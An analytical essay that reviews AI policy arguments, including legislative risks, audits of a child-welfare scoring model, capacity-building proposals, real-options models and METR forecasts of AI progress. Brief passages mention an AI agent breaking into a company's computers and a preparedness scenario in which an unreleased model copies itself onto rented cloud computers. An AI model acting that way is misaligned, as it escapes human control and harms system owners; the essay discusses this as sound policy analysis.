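Dickinson also makes the stronger claim that laws written specifically for a new technology tend to do harm. Part of his reasoning is that legislators lack the knowledge to write good detailed rules. For self-driving cars, they would have to understand the sensors and software, local roads, weather, and how much risk different people will accept. Much of that information is scattered among individuals, and some of it does not exist until people have to make a choice. A broad standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care, lets a court decide once the facts are known. However, companies find it harder to predict what a standard requires, and Dickinson grants that precise rules often work better where things change slowly.

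Dickinson expects large companies to shape any detailed rules. California rushed its Consumer Privacy Act through in 2018 to head off a stricter ballot measure, and legislators relied partly on lobbyists' wording. He acknowledges that the law gave people meaningful new rights, but he thinks it favoured companies big enough to absorb the cost of compliance. He also mentions a Mississippi law requiring social media platforms to verify users' ages. Bluesky, a small rival to the major platforms, stopped operating in the state.

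Political loyalties can also bias enforcement, because no agency can pursue every violation and officials have to choose among them. Dickinson cites allegations that the tax authorities singled out conservative groups under President Obama, though he also cites a scholar who concluded that they had followed proper procedures. He also cites critics' charge that the Trump administration investigated elite universities for political reasons. Amodei has a similar fear about the power to block AI models. General laws may not be safer, because an official who enforces a ban on "unfair" practices has more discretion than one who enforces a numerical limit. Private lawsuits offer better protection, because the injured person decides whether to sue.

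Dickinson's main example of a law that hardened is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Congress passed it in 1986 to deal with hackers who broke into sensitive systems, and it made exceeding one's "authorized access" an offence. In 1996 Congress extended it to practically any computer connected to the internet. Once office computers were common, an employee who checked personal email against company policy had arguably broken the law. Prosecutors could choose among a vast number of potential offenders, and companies used the law in ordinary business disputes. The Supreme Court did not narrow it until 2021, in the case of a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for personal reasons.

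The example supports his point that Congress does not repair old technology laws. It gives less support to his preference for writing laws broadly and letting courts work out their meaning over time, because the problem came from a vague phrase that legislators applied too widely. Judges disagreed about what it meant for decades before the Supreme Court settled it.

Dickinson and Frazier expect computing thresholds in AI laws to age similarly, as rules meant for a few giant models come to cover many ordinary ones. They suggest three safeguards if legislators must act. A sunset clause makes a law expire unless legislators renew it, and a sunrise clause delays it until, for example, the agency in charge has the expertise to enforce it. A required review checks whether the law reduced the harm it targeted. These safeguards would meet many of Dickinson's objections, but he and Frazier doubt that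 American politicians have the patience to use them. They conclude that doing nothing may be the best option, even leaving aside any financial value in waiting.

The argument is strongest when a bad rule would be hard to remove and money can repair the harm it addresses. Dickinson wants the law to respond after an injury, through compensation and enforcement. That works tolerably well for a misleading advertisement but very badly for an engineered pandemic, where there might be too many victims to compensate and no solvent defendant. Slow lawmaking keeps bad rules in force for years, but it also means that if a legislature waits for clear evidence of harm, its response will take effect years after that evidence appears.

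Dickinson's claim is about how legislatures behave, so their record with AI laws can test it. His warning about lasting damage will have been too pessimistic if legislatures regularly amend or repeal rules that have stopped working, if sunset clauses lead to serious reviews, and if small developers keep competing under the new statutes.

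## The case that policy weighs the wrong effects

A third group of critics thinks governments pay too much attention to machines that may never exist and too little to software already in use that helps decide who gets welfare, work and medical care. This complaint spread in 2023, as prominent researchers began to warn that AI might cause human extinction. An editorial in *Nature* that year, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, called such warnings unconstructive "fearmongering" and asked for serious discussion of actual risks. These critics agree with Amodei that governments underweight some of AI's effects, but disagree with him about which ones.

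### Who gains from the promise of general intelligence

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, set out a detailed version of this argument in 2025. It objects that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can handle as wide a range of tasks as a person can, has become "the argument to end all other arguments", since people can justify any harm or expense for a technology that might solve everything. It cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate on the grounds that people were not going to coordinate to solve climate change anyway. On this reasoning, building more data centres makes sense because AGI has the best chance of solving the problem.

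AI Now thinks the promise of AGI helps large developers in several ways. Companies attract investment in data centres by saying that AGI is close. Their method depends on huge amounts of data and computing power, so the money strengthens the few firms that already control both. Governments worry that a rival country will build AGI first, so they support their own companies with investment and light regulation. If AGI seems inevitable, officials also have an excuse to do little about the AI that people already live with. AI specialists are treated as experts on medicine or education, while nurses and parents have to fight for a say in how hospitals and schools use the technology.

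AI Now believes that warnings about extinction also portray AI as all-powerful, and that they encourage an arms race by suggesting that America must keep dangerous systems away from China.

Recent American politics supports the argument about promise better than the argument about fear. In September 2026, after several heads of AI companies had called for a slower pace, President Trump dismissed warnings of catastrophe as "a hoax", according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that industries can "self-regulate" and that rushed rules would lose the race to China. Johnson's reasoning is close to what AI Now describes, but Trump's dismissal makes it hard to argue that fear of catastrophe is distracting him from biased software.

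The claim that extinction warnings boost investment is also hard to establish. In a simpler explanation from *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed made people more worried. Even if the warnings did bring in money, that would not show that anyone paid less attention to present harms.

AI Now also cites a survey, published in March 2025, in which 76% of nearly five hundred AI researchers thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is old for such a fast-moving field, and AI can do serious damage without being AGI. But the argument does not depend on the survey, because a government can neglect a faulty welfare system whether AGI is two years away or fifty. AI Now does not dismiss safety, and its *Press Archives* for November 2026 describe its chief AI scientist,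 Heidy Khlaaf, as separating real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims".

### Nobody's job to check systems in use

In *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (2026), Gemma Galdon Clavell and Alexandra Magaard looked for published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia, and found fewer than twenty in ten years. In Latin America alone, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in the public sector, but often could not tell whether officials still use them.

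Governments have recently created AI safety institutes, small public bodies that mainly study the most capable models, looking for dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that these institutes will not close the gap because none has the job of monitoring systems after release or measuring what happens to the people those systems score. Richer countries have other forms of scrutiny to fall back on, but most of the Global South, they say, has none.

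They make this claim about the institutes as a group without going through each mandate, so there may be exceptions. The claim also concerns only what the institutes don't do, and it doesn't show that governments would have paid for audits if they had never set up the institutes.

A government can create such a mandate. In November 2025, New York's city council passed a package of bills that set up an office to oversee the AI that city agencies use (New York City Council, *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office, Other AI Initiatives*, 2025). A mandate may still achieve little. An earlier New York law required employers to have their hiring algorithms audited every year, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that fewer than 5% of the employers it covered published an audit.

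### A model that scored 3.9 million children

The most detailed case is a child-welfare system in an unnamed South American country. The government wanted to find children whose rights were at risk before serious harm occurred. Its model combined 280 pieces of information from sources such as the census, school records and criminal records, in a dataset covering 3.9 million children. Every month it produced lists for local childhood offices in pilot areas, suggesting an alert for any child in the top 5% of estimated risk.

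The trouble began with the choice of what to predict. No database records which children are in danger, so the developers instead had the model predict which children would enter a protection programme that separates them from their families. The auditors found that the developers chose this outcome because the model could predict it best. But many children suffer badly without ever entering such a programme, perhaps because it has no room or because nobody reports the case. The model therefore directed caseworkers towards children who resembled the agency's past cases, and could easily miss those the agency had always missed.

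The developers reported a score of 0.94 on a standard measure of accuracy, which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen child who was separated higher than one who was not. Only about 3 children in 1,000 were separated, and the model detected 73% of them at the threshold for an alert.

For 100,000 children, these rates work out roughly as follows:

- 300 children are separated from their families.
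- The model flags 5,000 children.
- The flagged group includes 219 of the 300, so the model misses 81.
- The other 4,781 flagged children are not separated.

Some of the 4,781 may well need help, but the model's target doesn't show how many. The 81 are more worrying, because a caseworker who hears that the model is "94% accurate" could reasonably give an unflagged child the lowest priority.

The errors also affected some groups more than others. Indigenous children received higher predicted risk than others, even though the developers had left indigenous status out of the model. Citizens were 1.62 times as likely as foreign children to get a high-risk prediction, probably in part because many migrant children lacked the identification number needed to appear in the records. The developers left 16- and 17-year-olds out of the training data, yet the system scored them every month. Risk scores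 rose as parents' education and local incomes fell, so the auditors concluded that the model largely detected poverty.

The evidence is limited because the auditors inferred the effects from error rates and did not track what happened to individual children. Outsiders cannot check the findings, because the institutions that commissioned the audit never released it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also have an interest, since their organisation, Eticas, carries out audits and they want funders to pay for more of them. Even so, the main flaw follows from the choice of target and does not depend on who reports it.

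The timing makes it hard to blame this neglect on fear of future AI. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT and before the safety institutes existed. Galdon Clavell and Magaard themselves mostly blame funding, because nobody with power over such systems has to pay for an audit. Brazil's national AI plan, for example, commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, with less than 0.5% for oversight and governance.

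Courts can sometimes fill the gap, as Dickinson would expect. In Buenos Aires, civil society groups challenged a facial recognition system that the authorities could legally use only to find fugitives. Court-ordered examinations found searches for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and the challenge succeeded in 2022. But people can't sue over a system they don't know about, and a family may never learn that a model has scored their child.

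### What African governments talk about

If fear of future AI were crowding out attention to present harms, official speeches and plans should show it. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, examined 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten African governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. They also studied AI strategies or policy frameworks from thirteen countries and the Union. They read each document in full and rated it by hand for tone, emphasis on development and attention to safety. They also rated how specific the strategies were about implementation. They decided against using software to sort the documents by topic because there were too few and they varied too much.

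All thirteen national strategies rated "high" for emphasis on development. Nigeria links AI to its ambition of becoming a trillion-dollar economy. On safety, six strategies rated "low", five fell in between, and only Nigeria's and Morocco's rated "high". The finding that governments pay little attention to safety therefore describes some countries much better than others. Leaders' speeches can also differ from their countries' strategies. Ethiopia's strategy rated "medium-high" on safety, but its speeches rated "low", and its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said "Our slumber worries me more than AI".

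When governments did discuss safety, they mostly talked about disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and jobs. They said little about the concentration of power or the risks of increasingly capable models. Present harms therefore got more attention in these texts than future ones, and the promise of economic growth got more than either. This fits AI Now's account of promise but counts against the idea that speculative fears dominate policy.

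Iluobe and Selvan want African governments to take long-term risks more seriously, so they had no obvious reason to play down crowding out. But their ratings involve a good deal of judgement, and they do not report checking whether other readers would give the same ratings. They also left out some material because of language barriers. Speeches and strategies show what governments want to be heard saying, which can differ from what they fund.

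### Testing whether one worry displaces another

The most direct evidence comes from three online experiments on the public, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance and ran the experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. Participants then rated various risks.

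As intended, the frightening headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms did not fall, and in the first study they rose by 0.18.

One result did point towards distraction: in the second study, people who saw the frightening headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, which makes some false positives likely, and after they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). In the third study, with 4,800 people, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance. The experiments therefore found no consistent distraction, a slightly weaker conclusion than the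 one in the paper's title. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

A single set of headlines is also very different from years of news coverage. The participants could rate every risk highly, whereas a finance minister has to divide a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but treats the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention as an open question. Budgets and staff records from before and after 2023 would be a better test of the institutional effect. To support the claim of distraction, they would have to show that equality or data protection agencies lost resources because these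 were moved to advanced AI, rather than because of ordinary spending cuts.

### Shared tools and real competition

Some policies would help with both kinds of risk. Independent audits need inspectors with a right of access and a duty to publish, whether they are testing a new chatbot or a welfare model. One incident register could record both an AI agent that broke into a company's computers and a hospital alarm that underestimated the danger to young women, a fault Eticas found in a Brazilian system. But the law has to cover both kinds of system, and the transparency laws that Anthropic supported apply only to developers of advanced models, so they would not make a welfare ministry report the failures of its statistical model. Auditors' skills also overlap only partly, because a specialist in biological weapons may know little about child protection.

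Research money is easier to see as a trade-off. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) points out that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, has directed $336 million to safety research focused on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. That money cannot also pay for audits. But other funders have made large commitments to AI in the public interest, including $500 million over five years from a coalition called Humanity AI, which, as far as Galdon Clavell and Magaard know, does not require independent evaluation of the systems in use. Cutting alignment research would therefore not automatically lead to more audits.

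Legislators also have limited time. In December 2026, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders were promoting a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until federal safeguards exist, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The pause would do nothing about a welfare model that is already running. State legislatures, however, have worked on both problems. California has passed laws on chatbots, deepfake pornography and safety disclosure by AI developers, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

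A draft federal bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, shows how a political bargain could set the two aims against each other. It combined transparency rules for the largest developers with a ban on state regulation of AI. In Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a coalition of campaign groups welcomed the transparency rules but objected to accepting the ban in exchange. A civil rights advocate quoted in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) said the draft would leave people exposed to discrimination in jobs, housing and health care.

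Sources disagreed about the ban's scope. The Washington Examiner reported that the bill would leave California's laws in place, along with an Illinois measure on the largest models. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, thought it would stop states from enforcing many existing protections, potentially including antidiscrimination requirements and AI safety laws.

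## The case for building capacity before writing rules

A government that cannot predict how AI will develop can still hire people who understand it, require developers to share what they know, and decide who would act in an emergency. Supporters of this approach think these steps would be useful under most forecasts, unlike a detailed rule, which is useful only if the forecast behind it was right.

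The fullest defence comes from Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*. Christoph Winter, director of the Institute for Law & AI, and Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow there, want governments to avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building up the means to regulate it competently later. The proposal is "radical" in the resources it calls for. In a text dated 20 April 2026, they urged governments to devote an "almost unlimited" amount of money, effort and political capital to keeping options open. The published essay uses "extraordinary" instead, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*, the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They reason that, with stakes this high, even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing would easily be worthwhile. That depends on how much good the measure does in the other 5% of cases, which they don't specify.

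### Four assumptions, and a fifth

LawAI's announcement of *Radical Optionality* (2026), from the same institute, lists four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what good and harm they will bring, or how best to govern them.
- A technology with such large effects and so much military importance will inevitably need some government oversight.
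- Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so society cannot wait until the systems exist.

A preview version by Winter and Bullock included a fifth premise, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. Dropping it makes the argument easier for pessimists to accept, but the essay still relies heavily on a similar assumption.

The first and last assumptions closely resemble the case that governments are behind. The second leads Winter and Bullock to a different policy, because they treat deep uncertainty as a reason to delay detailed rules.

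Winter and Bullock also reject leaving AI to the market, as some libertarian writers propose under the name "permissionless innovation", in which governments enforce existing law and encourage voluntary standards. They have some sympathy with this view, and think overregulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths by prolonging air pollution. But hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes comparably important to armies, governments will intervene whatever libertarians prefer, and an unprepared government may do so harshly or incompetently. Someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary commercial technology can reject the comparison with nuclear weapons.

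Strict precaution would forbid any risky activity until its developer proved it safe. Winter and Bullock object that this would block transformative AI for the foreseeable future, while authoritarian states continued their research. It would also give up any help AI might offer in preventing a pandemic or a nuclear war. They prefer the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run, which is roughly the missing fifth assumption. That rule is a weak guide here because the historical record contains only technologies that humanity survived.

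Supporters of building capacity first also don't trust governments to write good rules ahead of time. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost immediately. *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, a Lawfare interview (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026), also covers the risk that Europe adopts rules without the expertise to enforce them.

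### What governments would do now

Most of the proposed measures give governments information. They include transparency laws like California's, and reporting rules that require developers to give an agency details that would be unsafe or commercially damaging to publish. The Biden administration proposed such a reporting rule, which Winter and Bullock estimate would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on. Once these requirements exist, independent auditors could check whether companies' policies are adequate and whether the companies follow them.

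Whistleblower protection can help bring out information that companies would rather not report. If a developer had released a model as good at finding software flaws as Claude Mythos Preview without warning anyone, it probably wouldn't have broken any law, so an employee who raised the alarm might have had no violation to report. California protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address such risks. Winter and Bullock support a federal bill that would protect reports of "substantial and specific" dangers even when nobody had broken the law.

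Updatable definitions would keep a law from depending on a number that soon goes out of date. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have revised the threshold, but the legislature would have needed a new bill. Because letting an agency revise definitions gives elected politicians less say, Winter and Bullock want political supervision of the agency and limits on its authority.

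They would also establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI testing body, in law and give it much more money. Its British counterpart receives roughly ten times its current funding. They suggest a "reserve corps" of private experts the government could call on in an emergency. They also want detailed standards for protecting model weights from theft, because a government cannot control how people use a model that a foreign power has already copied. The standards would be voluntary, though the government could make them a condition of federal contracts.

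### What is hard to undo

Economists analyze choices like this with real options theory. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to invest later. It is most valuable when the future is uncertain and the investment is hard to reverse.

In *The Value of Waiting*, an essay from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) uses the theory to argue against passing AI bills. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a rule cannot be repealed and is equally likely to bring a net benefit of 10 or a net loss of 6. Passing it today is worth 2 on average (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6). If legislators wait a year, learn which outcome the rule would bring, and pass it only if it would be beneficial, the average value is 5 (0.5 × 10). Waiting is therefore better unless the delay reduces that value by more than 3.

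Rinehart adds that existing law already covers a lot, with more than 500 AI-relevant federal regulations, standards and other documents. He also says that if people are worried about existential risks, detecting them matters more than preventing them. But detection requires inspectors, tests and access to information, so his argument partly supports Winter and Bullock's.

Waiting and preparing keep a choice open in different ways. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how firms adopt AI, explains that waiting preserves a firm's flexibility but builds no ability, while a pilot costs money but leaves the firm better able to act later. It also repeats an older warning that a delay counts as a real option only if the holder has a credible right to act afterwards. Legislators may lack that right in practice. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in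 2023, which is why they oppose banning state AI laws before a federal replacement exists.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to the technology itself. Their model economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, it damages every sector using it, in proportion to how productive it has become, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. A planner acting for society should switch a sector only when

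extra output now > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss from being stuck,

where *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. Every year without a disaster lowers *μ*, so the planner gradually lets more sectors switch.

In their illustration, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and the average wait is 20 years if one is coming. Half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it when disaster struck, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The chance of a disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years. Their formula implies that only about 3% of sectors should be using the new technology after 20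 years, and a little under a third after 30.

With an improvement rate of 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. A technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly because the damage it could do grows with its productivity. Faster improvement also makes future output count for so much that a short delay loses little. This result holds only if a disaster would do more damage in a sector than the technology produces there. If the damage would be smaller, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

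In the model, companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. A government could correct this by taxing each sector's use of the technology according to the risk. If it knew too little to set those taxes, it could at least keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it seemed safe enough. By contrast, in a model by Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, remedies applied after harm occurs, especially liability, outperform prior restrictions in many scenarios.

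Acemoglu and Lensman warn that their results depend on their assumptions, and two matter a great deal for AI. The model assumes that people learn about the danger equally fast whether every sector uses the technology or none does. If using the technology reveals the danger, some early adoption is worth the risk. The model also requires the technology's growth rate to stay below the 4% discount rate, so it cannot represent AI that speeds up economic growth tenfold. It offers good reasons for caution where mistakes are permanent, but its figures of 40 and 60 years are not forecasts or targets.

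The disagreement is largely about which step is hardest to undo. Rinehart worries about passing a statute, Acemoglu and Lensman about adopting the technology, and Winter and Bullock about the years a government loses if it starts preparing late.

### Waiting, capacity and an early rule in numbers

To compare these worries on one scale, suppose there is a 20% chance of an AI disaster that would do 100 units of harm to an unprepared government.

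A government that waits can cut the harm from 100 to 20 if the warning is long, but suffers all 100 if it is short. Building capacity costs 2 in advance and limits the harm to 20 in either case. A poorly designed early rule costs 10 and halves the harm. The table gives the expected total, which is the cost now plus 20% of the remaining harm.

| Policy | Cost now | Total with long warning | Total with short warning |
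|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| Build capacity | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Poorly designed early rule | 10 | 20 | 20 |

If the government knew it would have long warning, it should wait. Otherwise, capacity is worth its cost of 2 if the chance of short warning is high enough. Capacity prevents 80 of harm in that case, so the break-even chance is

2 ÷ (0.20 × 80) = 1/8.

A minister who thinks there is more than a one-in-eight chance that warning of a disaster would be short should build capacity. The minister doesn't need to predict when the disaster will come, or even think it likely.

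The answer depends heavily on the chance of a disaster. If that chance is 5%, the break-even chance of short warning rises to one in two, and if it is 2.5% or less, capacity is never worth building. The break-even chance also doubles, from one in eight to one in four, if an agency facing a sudden crisis succeeds only half the time because its best engineers have left or ministers ignore it.

The calculation can also include Rinehart's worry about premature rules. Suppose the new agency has a one-in-five chance of imposing the bad rule anyway, at a cost of 10 and with no benefit beyond what capacity already provides. That adds 2 to the expected cost and again doubles the threshold, to one in four. Winter and Bullock reply that testing, hiring and reporting duties are not easily abused. Clark supports their recommendations but is less sure of this, since a determined government can stretch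 a power well beyond what its drafters imagined.

Early rules do worse in the table mainly because the example rule is poorly designed. A simple rule that cost 1 and held the harm to 20 would have a total of 5 and do better than building capacity. A requirement to screen orders for synthetic DNA might be such a rule.

Higher stakes also strengthen the case for early rules, which is a problem for an argument that relies on high stakes. If the rule halves the harm that remains after the government builds capacity, adding it raises the total from 6 to 14 for a disaster of 100, but lowers the total from 42 to 32 for a disaster of 1,000. In the second case, the government should both build capacity and write the rule. Winter and Bullock could answer that the rule's drawbacks grow as well, because it delays a more valuable technology. That may be true, but then they need the fifth assumption after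 all, or at least a view about the size of the benefits.

### Whether capacity is a way of not deciding

A critic might say that capacity without binding power lets politicians look busy while they avoid the hard decision about which findings would make it unlawful to release a model. An agency can test models and collect reports for years without anyone making that decision. Bullock (2026), in the newsletter AI Frontiers, conceded that he could not promise everyone would agree on when AI had become dangerous enough to regulate.

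This disagreement has already arisen. Amodei used to support transparency laws for much the same reasons as Winter and Bullock, but decided in 2026 that Mythos Preview had changed the evidence and that governments needed the power to block releases. Winter and Bullock cite the same model as a reason to protect whistleblowers, and in July Bullock was still advising governments to avoid overregulation for now. No government had written down beforehand what evidence would be enough to justify blocking releases.

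The best reply is to write if-then rules, like those Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors proposed in 2024, which take effect only when a stated condition occurs. Winter and Bullock include such rules among their flexible options. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) proposes them for public bodies, so that certain abilities or patterns of incidents would automatically lead to independent review or suspension. He doesn't test the idea, and it needs a reliable way to tell whether a condition has been met, which developers' own unverified thresholds don't provide.

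*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments work through specific emergencies, such as an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Someone has to notice, and an agency has to take charge and have the legal power to get the computers shut down. An agency with excellent engineers but no authority might therefore be of little use. In the paper's pilot study, some scenarios involving loss of control required as many as 12 of the 13 government capabilities rated, with no substitutes, so a single gap could defeat the response. The paper calls these results illustrative because the study rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice.

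Winter and Bullock leave this gap open on purpose. They accept that the classic AI catastrophes call for fast executive action, but they do not recommend broader emergency powers because a government could abuse them. They think this may already have happened in the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, where the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish a company over a contract negotiation. Their fear is reasonable, but without broader powers, the capacity they propose could be weakest when warning is short, which is when it matters most in the numerical example.

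Governments also lose some options while they prepare. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He points out that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while running it takes only a few, so governments can monitor training far more easily than use. But the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls every year, by estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold. If training takes the same length of time, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years at the slow rate, and fewer than 30 in two years at the fast one.

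Barnett classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, and he argues that regulation that permits such a release may fail to preserve the option of restraint. Keeping options open could therefore require some binding limits early. In the numerical example, if capacity came too late to recall a released model and left more than 90 of the harm in place, even the poorly designed early rule would do better. Barnett admits that nobody may be able to tell when the point of no return is near, and he takes this as a reason to act early, while most AI chips are in relatively few large data centres and governments can still find them.

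Winter and Bullock would say that a ban on frontier development has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, and that people who want one should support building capacity in the meantime. This is sensible as long as they don't have to give up stronger rules to get it. The Great American AI Act offered federal transparency in exchange for a ban on state regulation, which could leave states less able to regulate AI even as the federal government learns more about it.

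## What experts forecast and what official projections assume

How much warning governments get depends partly on how fast AI improves. The best-known measure of that speed comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems.

### METR's time horizons

METR has people carry out a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds in half its attempts. For example, a model that succeeded at 90% of ten-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 10% of day-long tasks would have a time horizon of two hours. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks results for models released since 2019, though METR sometimes skips a new model or measures it long after its release.

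Time horizons have grown exponentially, so small differences in the doubling time soon matter. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) that two of them had cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. METR had moved to a larger set of tasks that showed a faster trend, and new models had kept up with it. Over two years, a two-hour time horizon would grow to about 41 hours, or one working week, if it doubled every 5.5 months, and to 128 hours, or more than three working weeks, if it doubled every four.

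Such projections are easiest to interpret if each doubling is about as hard as the last. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this using results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises fairly steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons came from this 2-to-30-minute range, but recent growth did not, because the leading models are well past 30 minutes.

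The scale is also harder to apply to the most capable models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models continued to improve exponentially at some kinds of work that a computer can check, such as coding, but did less well at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

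A lot of paid work needs that sort of judgement. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares forecasts based on time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. He finds that real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and that the ones AI can complete are much shorter than the charts imply. OpenAI's internal time horizon at an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which he says has not released figures in the same detail.

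METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal research and reported in November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself.

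In informal self-reports, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, which is hard to reconcile with a mere doubling of progress. Either staff overestimate the help they get, or something else, such as computing power for experiments, limits what faster staff can achieve. The benchmark index is Anthropic's own version of a public one, and Naam's objection also applies to it, because benchmarks favour work that is easy to mark. The evidence for rapid progress is therefore good for coding and other work that is easy to check, but much weaker for other office work.

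### When AI might take over AI research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reacted strongly to METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

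Lifland and colleagues tried several methods. One extended the recent improvement in models' research skill in a straight line, and another extrapolated the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has taken over. They also ran their own computer model of AI progress and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate of the acceleration. The answers fell between early 2027 and the middle of 2028. The methods share much of their evidence, and METR's report influenced the forecasters more than any other source, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. METR would not have been surprised if the true acceleration were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. The forecasters want companies to pause or slow frontier development. They published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

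By their own assessment, which does not seem lenient, these forecasters expected too much progress in 2025 and too little in 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the group's scenario *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. Even their most aggressive forecast at that time gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration that, on their reading of METR's report, had arrived by November.

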